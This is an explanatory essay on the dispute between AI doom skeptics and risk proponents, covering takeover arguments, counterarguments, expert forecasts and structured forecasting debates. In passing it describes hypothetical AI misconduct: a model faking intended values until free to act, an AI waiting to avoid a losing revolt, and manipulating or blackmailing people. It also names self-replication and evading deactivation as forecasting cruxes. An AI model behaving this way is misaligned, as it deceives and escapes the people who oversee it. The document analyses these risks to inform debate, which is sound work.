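# Doubts about AI takeover: how doom skeptics and risk proponents disagree over the capability jump and the seizure of power

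## What doom skeptics accept and what they doubt

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Risk proponents think takeover or human extinction is likely enough to be a leading concern. Doom skeptics accept that AI poses serious risks but think AI-caused extinction or takeover is unlikely, and many worry more about what people will do with the technology. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, for example, Franzen (2026) is more afraid of humans using AI to oppress and kill other humans than of AI killing everyone.

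Takeover and extinction are different events. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne count extinction, near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy as existential risks, but not a world in which AI systems hold political control and people still run their private lives. That world would be a takeover, but it is debatable whether it would also be an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Two people who give the same probability may therefore be forecasting different events.

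### The chain of steps

Risk proponents usually reason along a chain in which every link has to hold:

1. AI reaches roughly human level.
2. It rises quickly to superintelligence, that is, AI far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.
3. Some of the systems are misaligned: they have goals that their makers and users did not intend.
4. Those systems can defeat human resistance.
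5. They do so before people stop them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, makes nearly this case. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that AI progress has no ceiling at the human level, that superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that these would very likely be the wrong ones, and that this would be lethal. They cite the board game Go as a precedent for the quick rise in capability. Within a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

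A capability jump is a rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within months or a few years. Proponents mostly expect it to come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI from human feedback, discusses this prospect in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). He thinks that within six months of AI fully automating AI research, the field could see more algorithmic progress than in the near-decade since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. A software intelligence explosion is such an acceleration driven by better algorithms alone, on a fixed stock of chips. Skeptics point to bottlenecks, which are inputs such as computing power or experiments that limit progress however plentiful the other inputs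 are. Christiano calls the evidence on whether recursive self-improvement can overcome them "very uncertain".

Doom skeptics usually grant that AI will reach human level, and many grant that some systems will be misaligned. They doubt that capabilities will rise as fast as risk proponents expect, that AI could defeat resistance, and that nobody would intervene in time. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, concedes a lot. The reviewer expects fast progress over the next decade and accepts the book's argument that engineers cannot design AI models to predictably put human values first, but disagrees with the book about physical power. The reviewer argues that a rogue AI would start with little hard power, the physical ability to coerce, and would face governments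 and companies that have plenty and want to keep it. These governments and companies could also consult their own AI, because rival labs would probably match the first superhuman system within months. The reviewer therefore thinks the relevant comparison is between the best AI and humans advised by the second-best AI.

The more links a chain has, the less likely the whole chain is to hold. If each of the five has a 60% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain holds about 8% of the time. At 90% a link, it holds 59% of the time. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith once reached roughly 5% by multiplying the probabilities of premises in this way. In the discussion of Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a critic raised the standard complaint, the "multiple stages fallacy". Anyone who splits an event into many steps is tempted to give each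 a middling probability and to forget that the later steps assume the earlier ones have already happened. This is a good argument against careless multiplication, but it doesn't establish the right probabilities.

Cappelen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to survival. Humanity survives if any one of four things happens: the science stalls, the world bans the research, powerful AI has goals that leave people alone, or people reliably detect and disable the systems that threaten them. If each safeguard independently has an even chance of working, all four fail about 6% of the time. To get the risk below one in a thousand, a skeptic needs more than 80% confidence in every one of them. The risk is higher if a single cause could defeat several safeguards at once. The three philosophers want skeptics to say which safeguard they rely on and how it would overcome its particular difficulty.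 A ban, for example, needs the whole world to agree, although each country gains by continuing the research. Their request is reasonable for someone confident of survival, but less so for someone who merely finds the case for doom unproven.

### Gaps in the basic case

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, is closer to the second sort. Her *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) reduces the case to three claims: superhuman AI systems will be goal-directed, their goals will be about as bad for humans as an empty universe, and such systems will take control of the future, quickly or gradually. She repeatedly identifies quantities that have to be large for the argument to work and that nobody has measured, without trying to refute the claims themselves.

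One doubt is whether advanced AI will be goal-directed enough to be dangerous. The danger is clearest with a utility maximizer, a system that always picks the action that scores best on one fixed measure of outcomes. More resources mean a higher score on nearly any such measure, so the system has an incentive to take control of everything. Grace points out that useful machines need not work like this. She imagines one made of a huge number of reflexes (if the body is in the hallway, move north) that reliably tidies a house and never looks for strange new ways to tidy it. Buyers want systems that can pursue an objective on their own, but they dislike systems that do damage along the way. She therefore expects economic pressure to favor systems that are somewhat goal-directed, but less so than a utility maximizer.

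Grace measures how bad an AI's goals are by the distance, *d*, between the values its trainers aim at and the values it ends up with. Humans' values differ without causing catastrophe, so *d* does not have to be zero. Image generators trained on photographs of faces almost never leave out the nose, and Grace thinks AI that learns human values from examples might miss by as little. She acknowledges that training might instead produce a system that understands its situation and fakes the intended values until it is free to act, in which case *d* could be any size. Her argument is therefore reassuring only to the extent that developers can avoid or catch such systems.

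Grace doubts that being smarter than people would be enough for an AI to seize power, because she attributes human dominance mostly to what societies accumulate and share, and little of it to individual intelligence. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day for a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from overseas. By this reasoning, an AI somewhat smarter than a person should achieve about as much as a brilliant human recruit. The Manhattan Project still took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. Grace concedes that AI systems would probably absorb shared knowledge and coordinate better than people do, which weakens the argument considerably. The danger then depends on the total amount of AI thinking and how much of it goes toward seizing power. She writes that AI amounting to slightly more than one von Neumann probably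 cannot take over the world, but AI equal to a million civilizations probably can.

The effort and resources needed for a takeover also matter. Controlling the universe would help Grace find romance, but it would take so much effort that the plan is laughable. Conquest might be much easier for an AI than for a human. The argument holds only if it is so much easier that conquest becomes the obvious move for most goals, which is again an empirical question. The speed of self-improvement is also an empirical question, because feedback loops run at very different rates and technology has long been helping to improve technology.

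Grace finally applies the whole argument to corporations. They pursue goals that do not match humanity's and can do things far beyond any individual, yet few people expect them to end the world. One can answer that corporations consist of humans, or that they are not smart or coherent enough, but then the case for AI risk has to state those differences and rely on them. She concludes that existential risk from AI is "a reasonable concern", but does not see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely.

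### Two targets

The pseudonymous writer titotal, a computational physicist, offered a simpler layout in 2023. Proponents often picture the space of possible AI motives as a large board with a tiny bullseye for the safe ones, so that a random throw is almost sure to miss. titotal objects that nobody throws at random. Developers build and adjust their systems to hit the target, and an AI that screamed profanities at everyone would not last long in development. There is also a board for abilities, and on it the bullseye is the power to conquer the planet. Most possible minds miss it, including the eight billion human ones. A catastrophe needs an AI that both wants to take over and is able to, which gives four outcomes:

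| | Does not want to take over | Wants to take over |
|---|---|---|
| **Cannot take over** | Flawed tool | Warning shot |
| **Can take over** | Friendly superman | Human extinction |

titotal expects AI to remain a flawed tool or a source of warning shots for a very long time, long enough for people to make it safe or stop building it. A flawed tool can do limited harm, by accident or in the wrong hands, while a friendly superman performs near-miracles for humanity. A warning shot is a failed or limited harmful act by an AI that alerts people before a worse one. Afterwards, people know which plan to watch for and put more money and talent into safety, so the next system is less likely to try and less likely to succeed.

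Several reasons support that expectation. All complex software has bugs, and they should be worst in tasks that nobody trained the system for, such as conquest. Any plan for world domination will include steps that no computer can work out in advance, so the AI will have to experiment, which takes time and leaves evidence. An AI that expects a more powerful rival with different goals to appear soon has a motive to rebel before it is ready. titotal also doubts that training produces fanatical maximizers, and a system that wants to do a reasonable job in a reasonable time has no reason to take over the world.

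Critics usually object that these arguments rule out particular scenarios without showing that humanity survives. Even if capabilities rise slowly and the first takeover attempts fail, they argue, people would still be living alongside systems that keep becoming more capable than they are. A system that is smarter than its makers and wants something different will eventually get its way, on this view, even if that takes a long time. Critics also suspect that warning shots will be rare, because an AI clever enough to plot against humanity would probably see that it would lose, and wait. And they think it is misleading to treat capabilities and goals as symmetric. Ability is useful for almost every goal, so both developers and AI systems have reason to increase it, while no comparable pressure favors one set of goals over all others.

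titotal replied that the smarter side wins a long contest, if it gets one, and that in a short contest the side with overwhelming resources generally wins. Had the Neanderthals controlled the entire planet, been able to wipe out modern humans with ease and understood what was coming, superior intelligence would not have saved the newcomers. But titotal agreed that the essay mostly addressed "imminent certain doom" and that longer-term dynamics are much harder to predict. This exposes a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's view on the larger dispute: how long people keep the upper hand, and whether they use that time well. In 2023 titotal suspected that human-level AI was decades away at minimum. The guess looks poor at the end of 2026. The four outcomes do not depend on it, but the hope of a very long spell of flawed tools and warning shots partly does.

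### Responsible AI skepticism

The philosopher Dan Williams describes a kind of skepticism that takes recent AI progress into account. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) starts from three claims that he calls the "superintelligence perspective". The first is that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, and progress will speed up dramatically. The second is that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than the most capable humans. The third is that those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive, whereas electricity and the internet took decades.

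Responsible AI skeptics doubt that package. They do not dismiss current systems as fancy autocomplete, deny abilities that AI has or is clearly about to have, claim that deep learning will soon hit a wall, or suppose that human abilities rest on something mysterious that no machine could copy. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to this position, acknowledges evidence against complacency, including the growth in AI's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. On software tasks, it has doubled every three to four months since 2024. His case for doubt begins with priors. The perspective he doubts predicts the largest and fastest transformation in history, and such predictions rarely come true.

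He then concedes that none of the skeptical arguments he knows of is conclusive. Skeptics must therefore allow that the other side might be right, and he thinks this should weigh heavily in collective decisions. He also grants that even the best of these arguments bear only on the speed and scale of change, not its direction. At most they show that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and change more gradual than proponents expect.

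A warning shot nonetheless differs from a takeover in speed and scale. If AI improves over decades, people have time to learn from failures, so a skeptic can accept the direction of AI progress and still think takeover unlikely. Someone could also accept all three claims that Williams questions and remain a doom skeptic, because they are confident that developers will give superintelligence harmless goals. A person who rejects rapid self-improvement, meanwhile, could still expect humans to lose control over the course of half a century.

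Other critics treat the warnings as marketing. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, cites the technology critic Paris Marx, who considers apocalypse a science-fiction storyline that hypes the companies' products and distracts from more ordinary harms. Wennerberg does not believe in the apocalypse either, but presumes that safety researchers mean what they say. Their motives do not affect whether an AI could seize power, so doom skeptics can leave the matter aside.

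### Where individuals stand

Timeline estimates from well-known people are mostly hard to compare because people have different events in mind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, separates several of these events, including the arrival of some capability, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, a visible takeover, and the death of everyone. Years could pass between them.

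Yudkowsky and Soares are at the pessimistic end, but their claim is conditional. Bensinger and colleagues, including both men, wrote in August 2025 that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". They give no percentage or date. A reader who expected governments to ban superintelligence could accept this claim and still think extinction unlikely.

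In 2023 Christiano put the chance of an eventual AI takeover at 22% and warned that his numbers shifted from day to day. On September 9, 2026, in the statement on joining OpenAI's board, he estimated the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. By November 16, in an interview in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he was saying that takeover within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three, unless development slows. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, reports that he said in lectures in Toronto that month that building AI by the fastest and easiest route would make takeover "something like a coin flip". According to Gibbs (2026),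 in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, he also told the audience there that an AI accident was the likeliest cause of death for most people in the room. Neither remark contradicts the 10% estimate, because the first assumes developers take the fastest and easiest route and the second has no deadline.

In a November 2026 post that Wennerberg reproduces, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave the group's highest short-term estimate, "maybe 20%" within a year. This was his estimate of the chance that misalignment would stop people from going about life normally, because they were dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage such as a major war, which is a much wider event than takeover.

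Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, made a forecast about a narrower event over a longer period. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* covers his September 2026 post, which put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. According to Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, he thinks current risks are low and worries about future systems that lack proper safeguards. Ten months earlier, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, posted as evhub (2025), he had called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but said he remained very worried about later ones. A skeptic can agree with him about today's models and dispute only the forecast.

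The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, is also a risk proponent, and has argued with the psychologist Steven Pinker over how far intelligence can rise. Grace is in the middle. Her 2022 essay gives no percentage for doom, and in a later talk, *Will AI end everything?*, she doubted the simplest form of the argument because "maybe the whole world together could still win out". titotal gave no percentage in 2023 either, but judged an accidental AI apocalypse far less likely than scenarios in which people keep AI safe.

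Williams counts Pinker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan among the responsible skeptics. Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy. People who think this way seldom give a number, so lists of individual estimates tend to overrepresent people who are worried. Surveys and tournaments among superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on world events) avoid some of that bias by asking every participant the same question.

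## What surveys and structured debates show about the disagreement

Katja Grace has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and answers common doubts about the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which includes a takeover that leaves people alive. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a minority with much higher estimates must have pulled the average up. The answers don't show why researchers differ, and publishing papers on machine learning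 doesn't prove that someone can forecast how the technology will affect the world.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, has organized debates to find out why people disagree about AI risk. In its 2022 tournament, specialists rated the long-run threat from AI much higher than superforecasters did. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. A smaller and more intensive debate, held in April and May 2023, offers a way to check this.

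### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the exercise in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must state each other's views fairly and look together for evidence that would move either side. The 11 skeptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) had all put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The 11 risk proponents, called "concerned" in the study, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. The study recruited them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded the project, and through the wider effective altruism community, where worry about AI is common.

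Over eight weeks, the median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median proponent put in 31. Participants wrote their reasoning on a private forum and met in pairs on video calls every two weeks. On these calls, each had to summarize the other's position before they proposed cruxes. Skeptics also got a reading list on AI risk and three question sessions with specialists, including one from DeepMind.

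Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. A takeover that left many people alive with a working economy would not count, so the forecasts cover a narrower event than takeover.

The median skeptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median proponent's fell from 25% to 20%. Most of this small convergence had little to do with the debate. Of the six proponents who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because the public and governments had started to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. By the end, the highest skeptic forecast was 2% and the lowest proponent forecast was 2.4%, but most forecasts in each group remained far from those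 in the other.

The strict definition explains some of the gap. Skeptics often argued that killing everyone is very hard because some people live in remote places. When the researchers asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median skeptic's estimate rose to 1% and the median proponent's to 32%. Many skeptics found their own numbers alarming, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

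The same team later published a peer-reviewed account, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), in the journal *Risk Analysis*. The paper's subtitle refers to the limits of adversarial collaboration.

### How to score a crux

The participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them questions that events would settle by 2030. They chose 33 for forecasts of about ten minutes each and four for forecasts of about an hour. For each one, a participant estimated how likely the event was and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers worked out the remaining number, the chance of catastrophe if the event did not happen, from the rule that a forecast has to equal the average of what it might become:

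P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C)

Suppose Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe. Her crux is whether AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, which she thinks is 35% likely. If it does, she would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28%. She must then lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't, because the two estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, have to average 20%.

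The value of information is the amount by which Alice should expect to change her mind. It can be written as

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

where D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) measures how far a new forecast q is from the old forecast p. The researchers chose a logarithmic scale because they consider a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. With base-10 logarithms, Alice's crux scores 0.0045. That is about 2% of what she would learn from an oracle that told her whether the catastrophe will happen.

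Most real cruxes scored about that or lower. Among the questions due to be settled by 2030, the most informative for proponents was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, among them Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, would say their estimate of the risk had halved. It was worth 2.43% of the oracle to the median proponent and nothing to the median skeptic. The most informative for skeptics was whether the median superforecaster would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more, worth 1.15%. Each side would therefore learn most by 2030 from a change of mind among people like themselves. Beyond that, proponents cared about progress in alignment, and skeptics about lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power. Several popular topics were worth nothing to the median person on either side, including US economic growth above 4% a year and a legal duty to test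 AI before release.

A second measure, the value of discrimination, shows how much closer two particular people would come once they knew the answer. The researchers calculated it for all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one proponent. The best crux was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. It was the strongest crux for 49 pairs if one counts both the quick and the long version. The pair in the middle of the ranking, under the pseudonyms Blake and Yael, made these forecasts:

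| | Chance that METR finds the abilities | Catastrophe by 2100, if found | Catastrophe by 2100, if not found | Catastrophe by 2100, before knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Blake (skeptic)** | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% | 0.20% |
| **Yael (proponent)** | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% | 22.9% |

If METR finds the abilities, the gap between the two grows from 22.7 to about 30 percentage points, because Yael reacts far more strongly. If METR doesn't, the gap shrinks to 19.2 points. To weight the two cases, the researchers took the geometric mean of the pair's odds, which gives a 22% chance of a positive finding. They put the expected gap at 21.48 points, 5.35% less than before, so about 95% of the disagreement remains. A plain average of the two gaps is slightly higher, at 21.7 points, apparently because the study scores disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

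The improvement comes mostly from the chance that nothing alarming happens and Yael becomes slightly less worried. A positive finding would also move the median skeptic from 0.1% to 1%, but that skeptic gave such a finding only a 1% chance. Someone at 0.1% cannot consistently expect to move much, because a chance above 10% of later exceeding 1% would by itself put today's forecast above 0.1%. Evidence available by 2030 would also still leave 70 years of uncertainty before 2100.

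The 5% figure applies to one question at a time. Nobody gave forecasts for several surprises happening together, although if METR finds those abilities, AI is probably also writing better AI. Some pairs would converge much more than Blake and Yael. For example, the METR question would close 23% of the gap between the skeptic Flint and the proponent Riley. Others would move further apart, because participants interpreted the same event in opposite ways. One proponent thought a positive finding would be somewhat reassuring, since it would mean evaluators could catch the problem early.

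The two groups also disagreed about explosive economic growth. The median proponent gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median skeptic gave 2%. Proponents found this question the most informative, though the answer may not come until 2070. Its value to the median proponent was 8.93% of the oracle's. Yet ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no difference. Some took it as a sign that people had managed to control very powerful AI, others as a sign that dangerous AI was close. Learning whether AI will transform the economy would therefore not resolve the disagreement about whether it will be dangerous.

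### Agreement about 2100, disagreement about what follows

Both groups expected powerful AI this century, which the study defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median skeptic gave it a 90% chance by 2100, and the median proponent gave it 88%. The participants also forecast the year in which AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future and have at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median proponent answered 2045 and the median skeptic 2450, with three of the 11 skeptics answering never.

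This disagreement is about the capability jump and what follows it. Rosenberg's team interviewed three skeptics and read the others' written reasoning to find out how four centuries could separate the two events. Some expected that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, as with self-driving cars. Others cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that physical skills are harder for machines than many intellectual ones, and thought AI would need physical skills to gather power in the physical world. A few expected a shortage of useful training data. The median skeptic also saw a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, because of cost or a collective decision, compared with 4% for the median proponent.

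Proponents replied that an AI would not need robots, because it could act through computer systems or through people it had paid, tricked or blackmailed. They also expected human-level AI to speed up AI research immediately. The two sides hardly disagreed about how soon powerful AI will arrive, and neither reply was about timing.

Over a longer period the forecasts look much more alike. At a participant's suggestion, the researchers asked about a cluster of bad outcomes: extinction through AI, a halving of the human population, or average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. The medians were:

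| At least one bad outcome from AI | Proponents | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| **Before 2100** | 35% | 7.6% |
| **2100 to 2200** | 3% | 12% |
| **2200 to 3023** | 1% | 20% |
| **None by 3023** | 60% | 70% |

(Medians taken from different people need not add up to 100%.) Over a thousand years, proponents put the chance of severe harm at 40% and skeptics at 30%. Proponents expect the danger to be over by the end of this century, whether or not the harm occurs, while skeptics spread the risk over ten centuries.

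The two groups may largely agree that AI could go badly over many centuries while still disagreeing about takeover. The cluster includes harm that people do to one another with AI, and skeptics gave human misuse a 4% chance of causing the drop in well-being by 2100, while proponents gave it 2%. For AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100, the skeptics' median was 0.02% and the proponents' was 12%. The agreement about the long run still matters for policy, because a skeptic who expects trouble in 2250 has a reason to support safety research now. The disagreement is then partly about how much time there is to do that research.

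These are forecasts of events without precedent, and there is no evidence that anyone can make them well. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitical questions whose answers were known within two years. Conditional forecasts are even harder. When proponents spent ten minutes on whether AI would cause two escalating disasters by 2030, their median chance of catastrophe given such disasters was 37%. When they spent an hour on it, the median was 17%, lower than their forecast without any disasters. In the 2022 tournament, a change of phrasing lowered the public's median estimate of existential risk from 5% to one in 15 million.

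The sample was also tiny, with 11 people in each group, and the organizers chose people because they disagreed. The gap between 0.12% and 20% is therefore partly a result of recruitment and provides little evidence of how opinion is distributed among forecasters or AI researchers at large. The findings about where the two sides disagree are more useful, though the groups are too small to rank many of the cruxes reliably.

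### The expert panel in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025 the institute has surveyed a much larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounts for about half the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. They also found that the great majority of forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were saying about imminent superintelligence.

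The panel's fourth wave, in November and December 2025, was meant to help show whether AI-driven research could set off an explosion in capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives mostly indirect evidence on that, such as forecasts of hiring, company valuations and data centers. The most telling result concerned a benchmark of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing. A reader objected that this score meant five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them. That makes the leap look smaller, but the model still reached the experts' 2030 forecast years early. The institute had found earlier that both experts and superforecasters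 underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

By the spring of 2026, panelists had changed their forecasts, though most not by much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in both the first and the eighth wave, nine months apart. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The experts' average expectation rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the respondents stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than a level and 11% went down by more than a level.

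In the same wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms strong professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every office-type occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. If AGI arrives this century, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Including the chance that it doesn't, the experts' implied probability of AGI by 2050 is closer to 40% than 50%. Superforecasters also expected faster progress on the time horizon, with AI completing eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030. Both groups predicted a horizon of about three and a half hours at that success rate for the end of 2026. METR measured just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos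 model before the survey closed.

This weakens the idea that superforecasters doubt catastrophe because they expect slower AI progress than specialists do, since on these questions they expect it slightly sooner. But the survey wave did not ask about catastrophe, and the superforecasters on the panel are not the nine from 2023, so it can't show what superforecasters now think of the risk.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the ninth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert survey, conducted in May and June 2026. Panelists estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, under two scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. With slow progress, the median expert put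 the probability of a catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. With rapid progress, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%.

Skeptics and proponents can both cite these numbers. The risk by 2100 is five times as high if progress is rapid, and in that case the median expert attributes about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI. But even if AI equals the best humans by 2030, the median expert still sees a 90% chance of getting through the century without such a catastrophe. Neither figure is a probability of takeover, which could happen without killing anyone. In their comments, some panelists doubted that deaths would ever reach 10%, because smaller disasters would serve as warning shots and lead governments to impose protective rules first.

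Experts and superforecasters do expect smaller disasters. Experts put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62%, superforecasters at 70% and the public at 35%. The median expert and superforecaster also gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but the order did not count because the models had already been released.

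*Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the tenth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert survey, includes a forecast relevant to people who worry more about human use of AI. If progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will turn authoritarian by 2040. The panel also considered the benefits of rapid progress, which could include ten more years of life expectancy.

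### Proposed explanations for the gap

One of two explanations that the 2023 debate tested fairly directly is that the sides don't understand each other. In a final survey, participants listed the three best arguments for each position, and the lists matched well. Skeptics could explain why alignment is hard and why AI systems with different goals might all seek resources, and proponents could explain why extinction requires many things to go wrong. Rosenberg's team calls this moderate evidence against the explanation. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the skeptics' list left out the first argument on the proponents' list, which was that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely.

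The other tested explanation was that the groups expect different things in the next few years. They do, but the best single crux closes about 5% of the gap, so these differences cannot explain most of the disagreement. The remaining explanations come from participants' comments, the researchers' impressions and readers' suggestions, and nobody has tested them properly.

Skeptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly and humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. Proponents started from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. Both accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI will kill everyone or that people will go on living safely alongside something smarter than they are. Neither starting point is secure, because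 humanity has never survived alongside a more intelligent rival, and the mammals had no control over humans' design or arrival, whereas people design AI systems and decide when to run them. Both groups can see these weaknesses, so their different priors may not fully explain why they disagree.

Proponents gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while skeptics doubted that such arguments can reveal much about the future. Teshi, a proponent, said the two sides start from different defaults. Skeptics multiply the probabilities of everything that must go wrong and get a low risk, while proponents multiply the probabilities of everything that must go right and get a low chance of survival. Both calculations are long chains, so a general distrust of long chains favors neither side until someone has established the default. A reader of the institute's summary asked whether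 proponents reason this way about other subjects. If they do so only about AI, it could be special pleading. The researchers would like to find out by repeating the exercise on other topics.

Another reader suggested that proponents' arguments are long because proponents carry the burden of proof. No one has built AGI, no technology has ever been able to kill everyone, and no supply chain runs without people, so proponents have to explain why the future will differ from the record. A third reader agreed but thought this was no excuse. This reader argued that complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one that fails to move people with a good predictive record is probably too weak to overcome that presumption. The reader would have thought differently if the superforecasters had raised their risk estimates to even 1% or 2%.

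That is a serious point against confident predictions of doom, but it has less force against a proponent who puts the risk at 10%. It also relies on the superforecasters' record on much shorter-term and more familiar questions. The underestimates in the fourth wave show that good forecasters can be too cautious about AI. The fact that no one has built AGI is also less reassuring when both groups think someone probably will by 2100.

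People who worry about AI may gather in the same places and reinforce one another. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the specialists had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Self-selection can have large effects. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before the discussion began. The question was adapted from one to which AI researchers had given 16.2%. The wording and dates also differed, so selection accounts for only part of the gap.

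The cruxes for 2030 fit this explanation, since each side would learn most from its own peers changing their minds. Rosenberg's team thinks the reason is probably innocent, because when people whose judgment you trust change their minds, they have probably seen something new. Selection also affects the skeptics. The organizers picked them for their low forecasts, and superforecasting has its own culture, including a strong habit of starting from base rates. Selection can explain why people with similar views end up together, but it doesn't show which group is right.

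The skeptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered more emails, so the researchers wondered whether they were more conscientious. The organizers had also suggested more reading and meetings to the skeptics, which accounts for some of the extra hours. Some early readers guessed that proponents were more open to new experience. No one gave the participants a personality test to check either idea. Even if the skeptics were more conscientious, they could still share a mistake.

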